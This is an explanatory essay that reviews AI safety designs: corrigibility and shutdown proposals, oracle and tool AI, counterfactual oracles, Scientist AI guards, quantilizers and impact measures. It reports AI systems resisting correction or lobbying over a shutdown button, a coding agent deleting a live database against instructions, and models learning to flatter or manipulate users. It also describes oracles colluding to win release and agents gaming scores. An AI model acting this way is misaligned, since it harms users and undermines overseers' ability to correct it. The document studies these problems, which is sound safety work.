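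The proofs also depend on conditions, most importantly that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function intact. To explore what happens without this condition, Holtman invented a cat that offers the agent free petrol cars in return for deleting the correction. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. When he added a penalty for changing the reward function, the agent refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars. A higher penalty would protect it against larger bribes, but would also make it spend more on protecting itself against unlikely accidents and make it easier to blackmail.

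Another condition is that the rest of the world must not react to which reward function the agent has. While trying to prove his result without this condition, Holtman discovered what he called "virtual self-sabotage". The agent builds a device that would wreck electric production if it detected an agent with only the new goal. The device never goes off, but it lowers the value the agent calculates for switching to that goal, and the correction subtracts this value. The agent therefore gets a larger reward from the correction, and in the simulations it lobbied for an earlier press to collect it. Holtman designed a second correction that removes this incentive.

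In a later paper, he described an agent that provably meets all six requirements but may still lobby people for other reasons. This shows that the requirements leave out part of what people want from a corrigible agent, though it does not refute the proof. Corrigibility also made the factory less efficient. The agent planned as if the button press would never come, even when it knew exactly when it would come, and in one simulation it invested in a petrol line that it never used.

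Holtman asked for someone to write a new simulator from scratch, because this would increase confidence in the result. No such replication or independent check of the proof seems to have appeared. Online readers disagreed about the paper's value. One found the proof intuitive, while another thought the many time steps made the mathematics harder without helping to make an agent corrigible. When someone called it "Holtman's neglected result", Holtman was amused and said he couldn't entirely blame people for neglecting a paper so full of dense mathematics.

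He is more critical of the 2015 paper's reputation. In his view it "somehow launched the myth that corrigibility is super-hard", although it showed only that one approach fails, and MIRI has never proved a general impossibility result. The paper supports him on this. He has also written that the technical problem is "mostly solved", which does not follow from the lack of an impossibility proof. He accepts that whether it is solved depends on what people mean by corrigibility and by solving it.

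Holtman has also changed his mind about why the 2015 formula failed. He first partly blamed a model in which nothing could alter the agent's utility function. He now says that the formula used a conditional probability where it needed a counterfactual, much as Soares and colleagues had suspected. That explains the coin and the arm, but not the agent's disregard for successors. His own correction avoids the conditional probability, and his agent was still indifferent to the unstoppable assembly line until he added the penalty.

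### Designs that came after

Elliott Thornley, whose theorem on the shutdown problem came up earlier, instead expects a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that agents meeting them allow shutdown, and a way to train agents to meet them. The training matters because it could work on a neural network that contains no utility function for engineers to edit.

He proposes training agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths but prefer better runs to worse ones of the same length. This lack of preference is different from indifference. Suppose an agent is indifferent between collecting three coins in a short run and five in a long one. If someone adds a coin to the short run, the agent prefers the short run and has a reason to bring about an early shutdown. An agent that has no preference between the two runs still has none after the extra coin,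 like the traveller with no preference between Kyoto and either Rome trip. The aim is an agent that will not give anything up to change when it shuts down.

To train this pattern, Thornley and his collaborators reduce an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. The agent does best by varying the length and collecting as much as it can each time. Cullen and colleagues reported results from such training in 2026, so work on this successor has gone beyond proofs. It is harder to test whether a much more capable agent would keep the pattern when a shutdown threatened something it had worked on for days.

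Thorstad objects that such training may reduce performance. An agent that won't spend resources to stay on when its operators want it off may also fail to take precautions against an accidental shutdown, such as charging its battery. Holtman's factory was similarly inefficient, since it invested in equipment that it would soon have to abandon.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to avoid this drawback. Its method asks the AI what reward it would expect if it could prevent changes to its goal without penalty, then uses these predictions to construct a new goal that accepts changes. This is close to Armstrong's idea of compensating an agent for what it would otherwise have earned. The paper says the method works for nearly any goal without sacrificing performance, and that earlier work had not specified goals that were both corrigible and competitive. Holtman would presumably dispute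 the claim about earlier work, but his simulations show an agent making wasteful investments.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single balanced utility function with five, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. The agent follows them in a strict order of priority, so no amount of success at the task can justify blocking the switch. Nayebi claims that this meets all five of the 2015 requirements, even when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, acts over many steps and makes copies of itself.

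Ranking the goals avoids the compensation that made the 2015 agent careless about its successors. But Soares and colleagues had already objected to a related idea, adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button, because an agent that still gains from misleading people will look for ways the penalty does not cover. Nayebi's ranking prevents the task from outweighing honesty, but it cannot help if the definition of honesty leaves something out. His guarantee therefore depends on how well designers can specify or train the four higher goals. He also proved that no general method can decide whether an agent that has been tampered with will remain safe, although checking is possible over a limited number of steps.

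In a podcast that Wilbin summarised, a researcher named Max said that effectively nobody works on corrigibility full-time. He would train agents to have corrigibility as their only goal, because an agent with any other main goal has reasons to resist correction. But he calls this plan "extremely dangerous" and would prefer to slow AI development down.

### A verdict for each version

The 2015 proof refutes the formula it analyzes. The other versions differ in what they require of an agent and in how far anyone has tried them.

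| Version | Refuted? | What it needs | Furthest trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's correction of 2010 | No | A utility function that engineers can edit | Formal statement |
| The 2015 formula | Yes | A utility function that engineers can edit | Toy simulation, which it failed |
| The 2017 corrections to rewards | No | A reward that designers control and good estimates of future reward | Formal statement |
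| Safely interruptible learners | No | A suitable learning method | Small trained networks |
| Holtman's agent | No | An explicit reward function that the agent plans with | Toy simulation |
| Thornley's training | No | Training that produces the right gaps in preferences | Small-scale training |
| Nayebi's five goals | No | Five separate goals in a strict order | Formal statement |

A "no" in the second column means less for some versions than for others. Armstrong's 2010 proof is a few lines long and easy to check. Holtman's is long, has had little scrutiny and covers only two of his six requirements. The interruptible learners have at least faced a test they could have failed. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind built a small simulated world with a stop button for learning agents.

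Armstrong's correction and Holtman's agent are obsolete for the chat assistants of 2026, which contain no explicit utility function to correct. The 2015 formula would also be obsolete if it had worked. Holtman anticipated this objection and argued that engineers could rebuild any highly capable agent as a utility maximiser without making it less intelligent. That may be true in principle, but nobody knows how to rebuild a language model this way.

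The methods that work through rewards are harder to dismiss, because developers still use rewards in training. But Armstrong and O'Rourke's proofs concern an agent that maximises its reward, and, as Turner argued, a trained network need not be one. Q-learning's protection against interruptions doesn't automatically carry over to language models either, because developers usually train them with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from what the model actually did. Someone would have to find out whether interruptions during training teach a language model to avoid them, and whether a correction like Orseau and Armstrong's prevents this.

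Thornley's and Nayebi's designs are recent and still under development, so they are not abandoned. Armstrong's correction is obsolete, and it is also untested because no one has run a trial that it could have failed. A small trial is now possible on agents such as the travel-booking program described earlier. Engineers could add a stop button, let the program disable it in exchange for a small penalty, and run the program with and without the correction. If the uncorrected program accepted the penalty to disable the button and the corrected one did not, the correction would have passed its first empirical test. The engineers should also let the program write a second program to do part of the work, and check whether it gives that program a stop button.

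## Oracle designs: whether chatbots tested them

Hundreds of millions of people now type questions into chatbots and read the answers, which is roughly how the advocates of oracles expected people to use advanced AI. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry, credits the name "oracle" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It is tempting to conclude that companies have deployed the proposal and that everyone can see how it turned out. But people have made three different claims for oracles, and chatbots provide better evidence about some than about others:

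- The safety claim is that a system that only answers questions is safer than a similar system that acts.
- The demand claim is that people would be content with a system that only answers questions.
- The incentive claim is that designers can reward an oracle in a way that gives it no reason to steer the world through its answers.

### Answering and acting

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) argued that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion paper, argues that people who disagree about nearly everything could agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an AI that acts in the world to have their own values, but all of them would want an oracle to answer accurately and stay where it is. Describing that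 behaviour takes far less detail than describing a whole moral outlook, so designers have less to get wrong.

Boxing an oracle does not make its answers any safer, but operators can also check a sample of them. They ask questions that people could solve given enough time, then pick a thousand at random to verify after the oracle has answered, so it cannot behave well just on the test questions. If all thousand answers are correct, the operators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of its answers to such questions are wrong. But one dangerous answer in ten thousand could easily escape this test, and people would most want a superintelligent oracle for questions they cannot check.

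Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, had already argued against the idea that an oracle would need no goals. Even telling someone the time, which doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, depends on having learned to turn one's head and earned the money for a watch. A superintelligent oracle would have to decide what to find out, which methods to try and how to improve its own code. Yudkowsky thought a search that powerful would be dangerous whatever its purpose, and that a careless design might fill the universe with tiny users asking easy questions. He argued that building a safe oracle is much the same problem as building an acting AI with good values, though he did not claim that an oracle was impossible to build.

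Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that this debate had overlooked a simpler kind of system, which he called a tool. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. A user who dislikes the route changes the settings, and the program has nothing to gain by tricking her. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given their data, but the tool then explains the result to the user, whereas the agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, and Karnofsky expected the same of advanced AI.

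The separation matters most when the highest-scoring plan is terrible. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would display both and let the user choose.

Critics replied that the explanation itself is a problem, because a real plan may have thousands of steps and the tool has to select what the user sees. If it selects whatever leads to the best result, it is optimising her reactions. One commenter imagined a patient asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells her that she will soon die whatever she does, and she despairs and ends her life, which gets rid of the disease without spending any money. So a tool is safe only if its designers don't score explanations by their effects on the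 user, which requires the incentive claim.

Chatbots support Karnofsky's view to some extent. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, an online discussion from 2023, a participant recalled MIRI's 2017 account of how hard it would be to make an AI fill a cauldron without flooding the room. They noted that ChatGPT interprets most requests with a good deal of common sense, and expected that a robot run by a similar model would fill the cauldron and stop. Another participant credited this common sense to training on human language, which teaches a model what people normally mean. Much of the powerful search that worried Yudkowsky happens in the program that trains a chatbot, while the finished model can answer a question without trying to acquire more computers.

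Agents provide a more direct comparison, because developers now use the same models as chatbots and as agents. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a user's live database despite an instruction to change nothing. A chatbot could have caused that loss only by getting somebody to type the command. The safety claim therefore looks right for systems about as capable as today's. But Armstrong and his co-authors worried about an oracle that could talk almost anyone into typing such a command, and current chatbots are weak evidence about that case.

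### Why answers were not enough

The essayist Gwern Branwen predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out to agents, partly because people are slow. If a human supervisor takes up half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the trading speed.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that writes software. Suppose the model takes one minute to write a change, and a programmer takes nine to paste it in, run it and copy back the error message. A model ten times as fast shortens the cycle from 10 minutes to 9.1. Letting the original model run the code itself could shorten it to little more than one minute. As the model gets faster, the programmer's work takes up a larger share of each cycle.

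Human supervision can also stop improving the results. Gwern's example is chess in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will give better answers, because a system that can choose which data to look at, how long to think and which programs to run can learn more than one that works with whatever data it receives. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when declining is best, and it allows for a tie. Chatbots answer many questions better when they can search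 the web or run a calculation, which fits his stronger claim that agents will be better than tools.

Karnofsky allowed that a tool might take a few simple, approved actions, such as a Google search, to collect data, and that its owners might gradually give it more freedom as it proved reliable. Developers have followed a similar path with chatbots, and each new permission has brought the product closer to an agent.

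Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gave the most developed case on the other side. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as a translation service that surpasses any human translator without pursuing anything else. He claimed in a chapter title that general agents "offer no compelling value". Companies built many bounded services, but they also found many customers for general agents.

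OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and announced four months later that it would connect the chatbot to other companies' services, including travel booking. In 2025 it released Operator, which clicks through websites, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits and runs programs. By 2026, Biyani and colleagues could use recordings of agents' software work for their shutdown tests.

During the 2023 discussion, one participant credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in chatbots but thought Gwern's prediction was ultimately proving more accurate. Another thought both had been fairly wrong, because the new systems were much more general than Karnofsky's side had expected but hardly agents at all. The claim that such systems were hardly agents was out of date within two years.

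The demand claim is therefore false if it means that people would settle for answers when they could also buy agents. The evidence comes from a market where agents were allowed, so it does not show what would happen under a ban. In 2012, a commenter on Karnofsky's argument claimed that people always build what they can, as with the atomic bomb. Another replied that nobody seems to have built a cobalt bomb, but conceded that such weapons need enormous facilities, whereas an agent might need only know-how once computers were powerful enough. The failure of the demand claim is a serious problem for anyone who hopes companies will choose oracles voluntarily, but it is not evidence that oracles are unsafe.

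### How an accurate forecast can steer the world

Suppose a banking supervisor asks an oracle whether a bank will fail this month. If nobody reads the forecast, the risk of failure is 10%. If the oracle publishes a forecast of failure, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the risk rises to 95%. If it publishes a forecast of survival, they relax and the risk falls to 5%.

An oracle that earns one point for each correct forecast would average 0.95 points whether it forecast the bank's survival or its failure, so it has no reason to choose the forecast that saves the bank. If the risk of failure after a forecast of survival were 6% instead of 5%, that forecast would average only 0.94 points. The oracle would then forecast failure, and depositors would probably make the forecast come true.

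Allowing the oracle to state a probability doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that publishing the probability q makes the risk 0.05 + 0.9q, which gives the same 5% and 95% as before when q is 0 or 1. The oracle pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the bank fails and q² if it survives. On average it pays

(0.05 + 0.9q)(1 − q)² + (0.95 − 0.9q)q² = 0.05 + 0.8q − 0.8q²

This is lowest, at 0.05, when q is 0 or 1, and highest, at 0.25, when q is 0.5. Yet 50% is the only forecast that matches the risk it creates, since 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5. The oracle does best by announcing 0% when it predicts that the resulting risk will be 5%, or 100% when it predicts 95%.

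The squared penalty is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting what she believes, provided that her report doesn't affect the outcome. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when it does, the reports with the best expected score generally differ from the forecaster's beliefs. If there are two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, designers can choose a rule whose best report is as close as they like to one that matches the risk it creates. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. A forecast that matches the risk it creates may also be harmful. In the example, the honest forecast of 50% is five times the risk the bank would face if nobody read the forecast.

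A forecaster can influence events without any incentive to do so. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the name "performative prediction" to forecasts that influence what they predict, and analysed what happens when developers keep retraining a model on the results. Suppose the bank model first forecasts a 10% risk of a crisis, which is the risk when nobody reads its forecasts. Publishing that forecast raises the risk to 14%. Developers retrain the model to forecast 14%, which raises the risk to 17.6%, and retraining it to forecast 17.6% raises the risk to about 20.8%. The forecasts gradually approach 50%, although the model has no aim of causing a crisis. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) similarly warns that an AI with no awareness of its situation could produce a self-fulfilling prophecy.

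### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs to stop an oracle from steering people. They deliberately assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises its reward. They also assumed that at least one answer it could give would eventually lead people to release it, and that being released would bring it the highest possible reward.

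Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only if nobody reads its answer. Once it has answered, the system usually shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and then shows people the answer. But occasionally, at random, it erases the answer before anyone sees it. An automatic program keeps a private record, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. An answer that manipulates its readers gains the oracle nothing, because the reward is zero whenever there are readers. Its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads what it wrote. This resembles the concert robot that acts as though staff will check every guest, except that here the oracle acts as though the system will erase every answer.

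For the troubled bank, the counterfactual oracle reports a 10% risk. Publishing that figure raises the risk to 14%, so the supervisor has to remember that the forecast describes a world where it isn't published. This can be an advantage because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future dangers want predictions that they can then prevent from coming true.

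Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the system erased the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If investors saw the forecast, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise make 6 made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 when the network forecast 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on these but not on published ones, as the design intends. A forecaster scored on published forecasts would have done best by forecasting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

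The experiment shows clearly what a counterfactual oracle predicts, but it did not test whether the design prevents manipulation, because the network could not plan and had nobody to manipulate. Armstrong and O'Rourke also did not report training a second network on published forecasts, a comparison that would have shown whether the erasures made a difference.

Erasure makes training slow. If the system erases 1% of answers, collecting 5,000 scored forecasts takes 500,000 questions. Raising the rate to 10% cuts this to 50,000, but then one question in ten goes unanswered. The supervisor cannot solve this by giving erased questions to a second oracle, because the first might foresee that and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Some questions also require people to act without the answer. An oracle can learn to predict whether a medical treatment will work, for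 example, only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure and the program can measure the result.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, also by Holtman, describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. Users then receive every answer, but the quality of the answers depends on how well the system can model a world in which nobody reads them.

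Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a short list that people have already judged safe. For example, an investor could list ten companies and ask which one's shares will do best next week. The oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst and something in between for the rest. People always read the answer, so there are no erasures and every question can produce a reward. The oracle must maximize only its next reward, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message across many individually harmless answers.

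Several oracles could do the same thing together. Suppose people think that any message of up to 5 bits is safe. Five bits can distinguish 32 answers, but a question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each. This is safe if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, the oracles might combine their halves into a message that gets both of them released. Drexler was more optimistic and argued that collusion among oracles is fragile and easy to disrupt.

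A short list of possible answers does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, however. An oracle that can only answer "fail" or "survive" can still determine what happens to the bank, and Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that such questions are the worst ones to ask. A low-bandwidth oracle is best suited to questions whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a way to judge advice that is hard to verify. If the oracle recommends a research project, a funder pays for that project and another picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

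### What chatbot training rewards

The early stage of chatbot training has something in common with erasure, because the network learns from millions of predictions that did not affect their outcomes. It cannot change the next word of an old book by predicting it. This is less true of recent text, some of which people wrote with earlier models or in response to them.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered how to use such a predictor safely. Someone who wants help with a research problem could give the model the opening of a future paper by a good researcher and have it predict the rest. They warned that predictions might influence the events they describe, and that a model predicting text from the future might predict, and so produce, what a dangerous AI had written. These warnings apply to a model that only predicts, but companies train their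 chatbots further.

Fine-tuning does almost the opposite of what a counterfactual oracle requires, because it rewards answers that a reader, or a program standing in for one, rates highly. An answer that influences the reader, by flattery for instance, can therefore earn a higher reward than an accurate one.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded such behaviour. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and treated the others normally. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of ChatGPT that had made it excessively flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

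These results show that rewarding a system for its readers' reactions can teach it to manipulate those readers. None of the models was trained with erasure, so the results don't show whether erasure would prevent this. The low-bandwidth oracle also needs to care only about its next reward. In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues found that some learning systems meant to do this learned to influence later rewards. In simple tests, they corrected the problem by regularly moving the learners between environments, so that the learners did not benefit from their own earlier influence.

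Chatbots therefore do not test the incentive claim, so the most important part of Armstrong and O'Rourke's two designs remains untested. Nobody has refuted the designs, and they are not obsolete, since designers can control rewards in training and a program can check many forecasts automatically. Developers already train language models to forecast events whose outcomes are known, which is an easy substitute for erasure if the forecasts played no part in those events. It is unclear whether such training affects what a model does once people read its forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument assumes a reward-maximising oracle, so Turner's doubt about trained networks applies here too.

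Researchers could test the counterfactual design on a small scale by simulating a market in which traders react to forecasts, then training one language model on published forecasts and another only on forecasts erased before the traders see them. If only the first model learned to push prices towards its own predictions, the erasures would have worked. If both did, the design would have failed on a modern system.

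### Bengio's Scientist AI

In February 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea of an AI that explains and answers but does not act. They called it Scientist AI, and in June Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving more weight to the more probable theories. Bengio hopes that a system trained to estimate what is true will have no reason to please or manipulate anybody, which is a new version of the incentive claim.

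Scientist AI does not depend entirely on the demand claim, because one of its intended uses is as a guard for agents. The guard would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause serious harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high. Customers could keep their agents, and because the guard is software, it need not slow them down as much as the human supervisors in Gwern's examples do.

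In 2024 Bengio and another group of colleagues worked out how cautious such a guard should be when it is unclear which theory is right. Suppose one theory has a 95% probability and puts the risk of harm from an action at 1%, while the other has a 5% probability and puts the risk at 60%. The average risk is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 4%, so a guard with a 5% limit would allow the action. A more cautious guard would use the highest risk that any reasonably plausible theory predicts, and would block the action. The researchers proved bounds on the true risk under certain assumptions. The 2025 proposal added a research plan, but no trained Scientist AI to test.

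Most of the old objections to tools also apply to Scientist AI. A commenter told Karnofsky in 2012 that "tools can be used to build agents". Anyone with a good enough predictor could ask it which action best serves some goal, carry out the action and repeat. Competitors might also not use a guard. A reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* made a similar point in 2008, warning that people who built a cautious oracle might soon be overrun by robots that somebody else had built. Bengio's proposal addresses competition only if companies install guards voluntarily or governments require them.

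The guard's forecasts also affect the outcomes they predict. If it forecasts harm, the operators stop the action and the harm never happens, so an honest forecast would prove false. The guard therefore has to estimate what would happen if the agent went ahead anyway. Drexler recommended something similar for advice in general, arguing that an adviser who predicts the result of each option separately need have no reason to push the client towards one of them.

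Estimating risks this way leaves a gap in the guard's training data. Operators see the results of the actions it allows but not those it blocks, so they cannot easily tell a correct warning from a false alarm. In ordinary use, the guard would learn only from actions it considered safe, unlike a counterfactual oracle, which learns only from answers that people never see. LawZero could fill part of the gap by running blocked actions in a simulation, if the simulation is realistic enough to show the harm.

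## Sorting other proposals, and cases the three labels do not fit

Utility indifference and oracles each took a long argument to classify. A shorter procedure will do for a first look at other old proposals, as long as whoever applies it writes down the exact claim before starting. It has five questions, in this order:

1. Is the claim precise enough to fail? If nobody can describe a result that would count against it, its author never specified it, and the other questions have nothing to work on.
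2. Has anyone shown that it fails on its own target system? If so, the proposal is refuted.
3. Do present systems have the features it needs? If they don't, it is obsolete for now.
4. What is the highest grade of trial it has had, and could it have failed that trial? If it has had no such trial, it is untested.
5. Do developers already use the mechanism under another name? If so, practice has absorbed it.

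Refutation comes before obsolescence because new technology can reverse obsolescence but not refutation. A proposal that gets past question 1 should go through all the remaining questions, since more than one label may apply.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a milder alternative to agents that maximise. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. A maximiser considers every possible trading plan, and the most profitable one may wreck the market.

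A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a trusted source of actions such as the plans human traders would come up with. It ranks these plans by expected profit, keeps the best fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01), and picks one at random, in proportion to how often the traders would have chosen it.

Suppose one human plan in a million would cause a crash. In the worst case all of these plans are in the top 1%, where they make up 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001 of the plans, so the quantilizer causes a crash at most once in ten thousand choices. In general it picks no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base rate. The designers don't need to know which plans are dangerous. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one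 rotten apple in it.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. Suppose the score leaves out something the designers value, and human demonstrators lose an average of 2 points of this hidden value per action. If no action has a positive hidden value, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses at most 2 / 0.1 = 20 points per action on average. But suppose some actions have hidden benefits of up to 5 points. The 90% of actions that the quantilizer discards might all have these benefits, which would add 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points to the demonstrators' average. For that average to be −2, the other 10% must contribute −6.5 points, so the quantilizer, which chooses only from that 10%, could lose 6.5 / 0.1 = 65 points per action. If the hidden benefits have no limit, the guarantee fails and plain imitation is safer.

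The guarantee also assumes that the demonstrators' own hidden losses are small. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes she often makes herself.

Carey also trained small networks on three games with misleading scores. A car in a valley earned points for being far to the right, although the aim was to reach the finish quickly. A hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although it was supposed to travel. A pinball player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximised the score exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers outperformed them.

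Plain imitation was harder to beat. A quantilizer that copied the best 1% of the hopping demonstrations clearly did better than imitation, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two games, including pinball, the only one of the three for which the guarantee holds. A shortage of data may partly explain this, since keeping the best quarter of 380 recorded pinball games leaves only 95 to learn from. Still, a quantilizer takes more risk than an imitator, so it needs to perform better to be worth using.

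Risks also add up over many choices. Ten thousand choices, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a crash, could cause one crash on average. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to many-step problems and shows that computing the answer is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

*Embedded Agency* puts the main objection as a question: "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?" A badly chosen distribution can undo the benefit. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers that start by treating every available outcome as equally likely. If 90 of 100 outcomes require the agent to stay switched on, then for most goals, most of the top outcomes will too. This result doesn't carry over to a base distribution of human actions, because people rarely disable off switches.

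### Sampling and drift penalties in language models

A language model has a base distribution, because it assigns a probability to everything it might write. Developers often have a model write n answers to a request and keep the one that a second network scores highest. This method, best-of-n sampling, has nearly the same guarantee as a quantilizer, with n in place of 1/q. If the model writes a particular answer once in a million attempts, then with 100 samples per request the user will see that answer at most once in ten thousand requests.

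During reinforcement learning, developers also commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting point. They measure drift with the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's outputs. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action it keeps by about 1/q, so its divergence is log(1/q), or about 4.6 nats for q = 0.01 with the natural logarithm.

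But a limit on the average is much weaker than a limit on every action. A quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most 2.2%. A model with the same divergence but no limit on each action can raise it to about 76%.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem, which arises when the base is a learned imitation of trusted people. Suppose one hypothesis is that these people always behave decently, and another is that they behave decently until an unprecedented event and then do whatever earns the most reward. Everything the imitator has observed fits both hypotheses, so it cannot rule out the second. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe than the first, an ideal reasoner gives it at least about a millionth as much weight. Once the event occurs, reinforcement learning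 can make the system act on the second hypothesis, even if the people would never have behaved that way, and this adds a one-time divergence from the base of about 14 nats. More training data barely helps, because new situations keep occurring.

They tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when a student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the base for the teacher. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student gave empty replies. The teacher also changed its line spacing to fit in more of these silent exchanges.

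A budget of 10 nats produced a milder version of the same behaviour. A difference of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real conversation in 22,000 has such a silent teacher. The agent's behaviour was still close to the model's, but not to that of the people whose writing the model had learned from. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of transcript pairs.

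Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's limits. The theorem is about an idealised reasoner nobody can build, and the silent teacher was a nuisance rather than a danger. As a remedy, they changed the principle from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it and asks for help when the hypotheses disagree, but no one yet knows how to build a practical version.

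Nothing here refutes Taylor's bound, but Cohen and colleagues show that a quantilizer whose base is a learned model limits harm only relative to what the model would do, which may be worse than what people would do. Quantilizers aren't obsolete, because language models supply both components they need. A small trial of quantilizers had mixed results. Developers use the same mechanism daily in best-of-n sampling, but without the trusted distribution that made it a safety proposal. They start from a model of internet text, which contains a lot of bad advice.

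### Impact measures

Designers cannot list everything a robot should leave alone. Impact measures penalise an agent for changing the world much, whatever it changes. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures change by how well the agent could still pursue other goals. The designers give it a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and adjust its reward R to

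R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here s is the current situation, a is an action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and λ sets how severe the penalty is.

Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals and could score 10 on each if it did nothing. A shortcut earns a reward of 1 but knocks over some paint, which reduces these scores to 6 and 8, for a penalty of (4 + 2) / 20 = 0.3. A careful route earns 0.9 and leaves the scores at 10 and 9, for a penalty of 0.05. Multiplying each penalty by λ = 0.67 and subtracting it from the reward leaves about 0.80 for the shortcut and 0.87 for the careful route, so the robot chooses the careful route even though neither goal involves paint.

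AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent about to be shut down could hide without penalty, because hiding increases what it can achieve.

Turner and his co-authors tested AUP in five tiny grid worlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt and blocking a pallet. The full version passed in all five worlds, and an ordinary learner failed in the first three. Even five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects.

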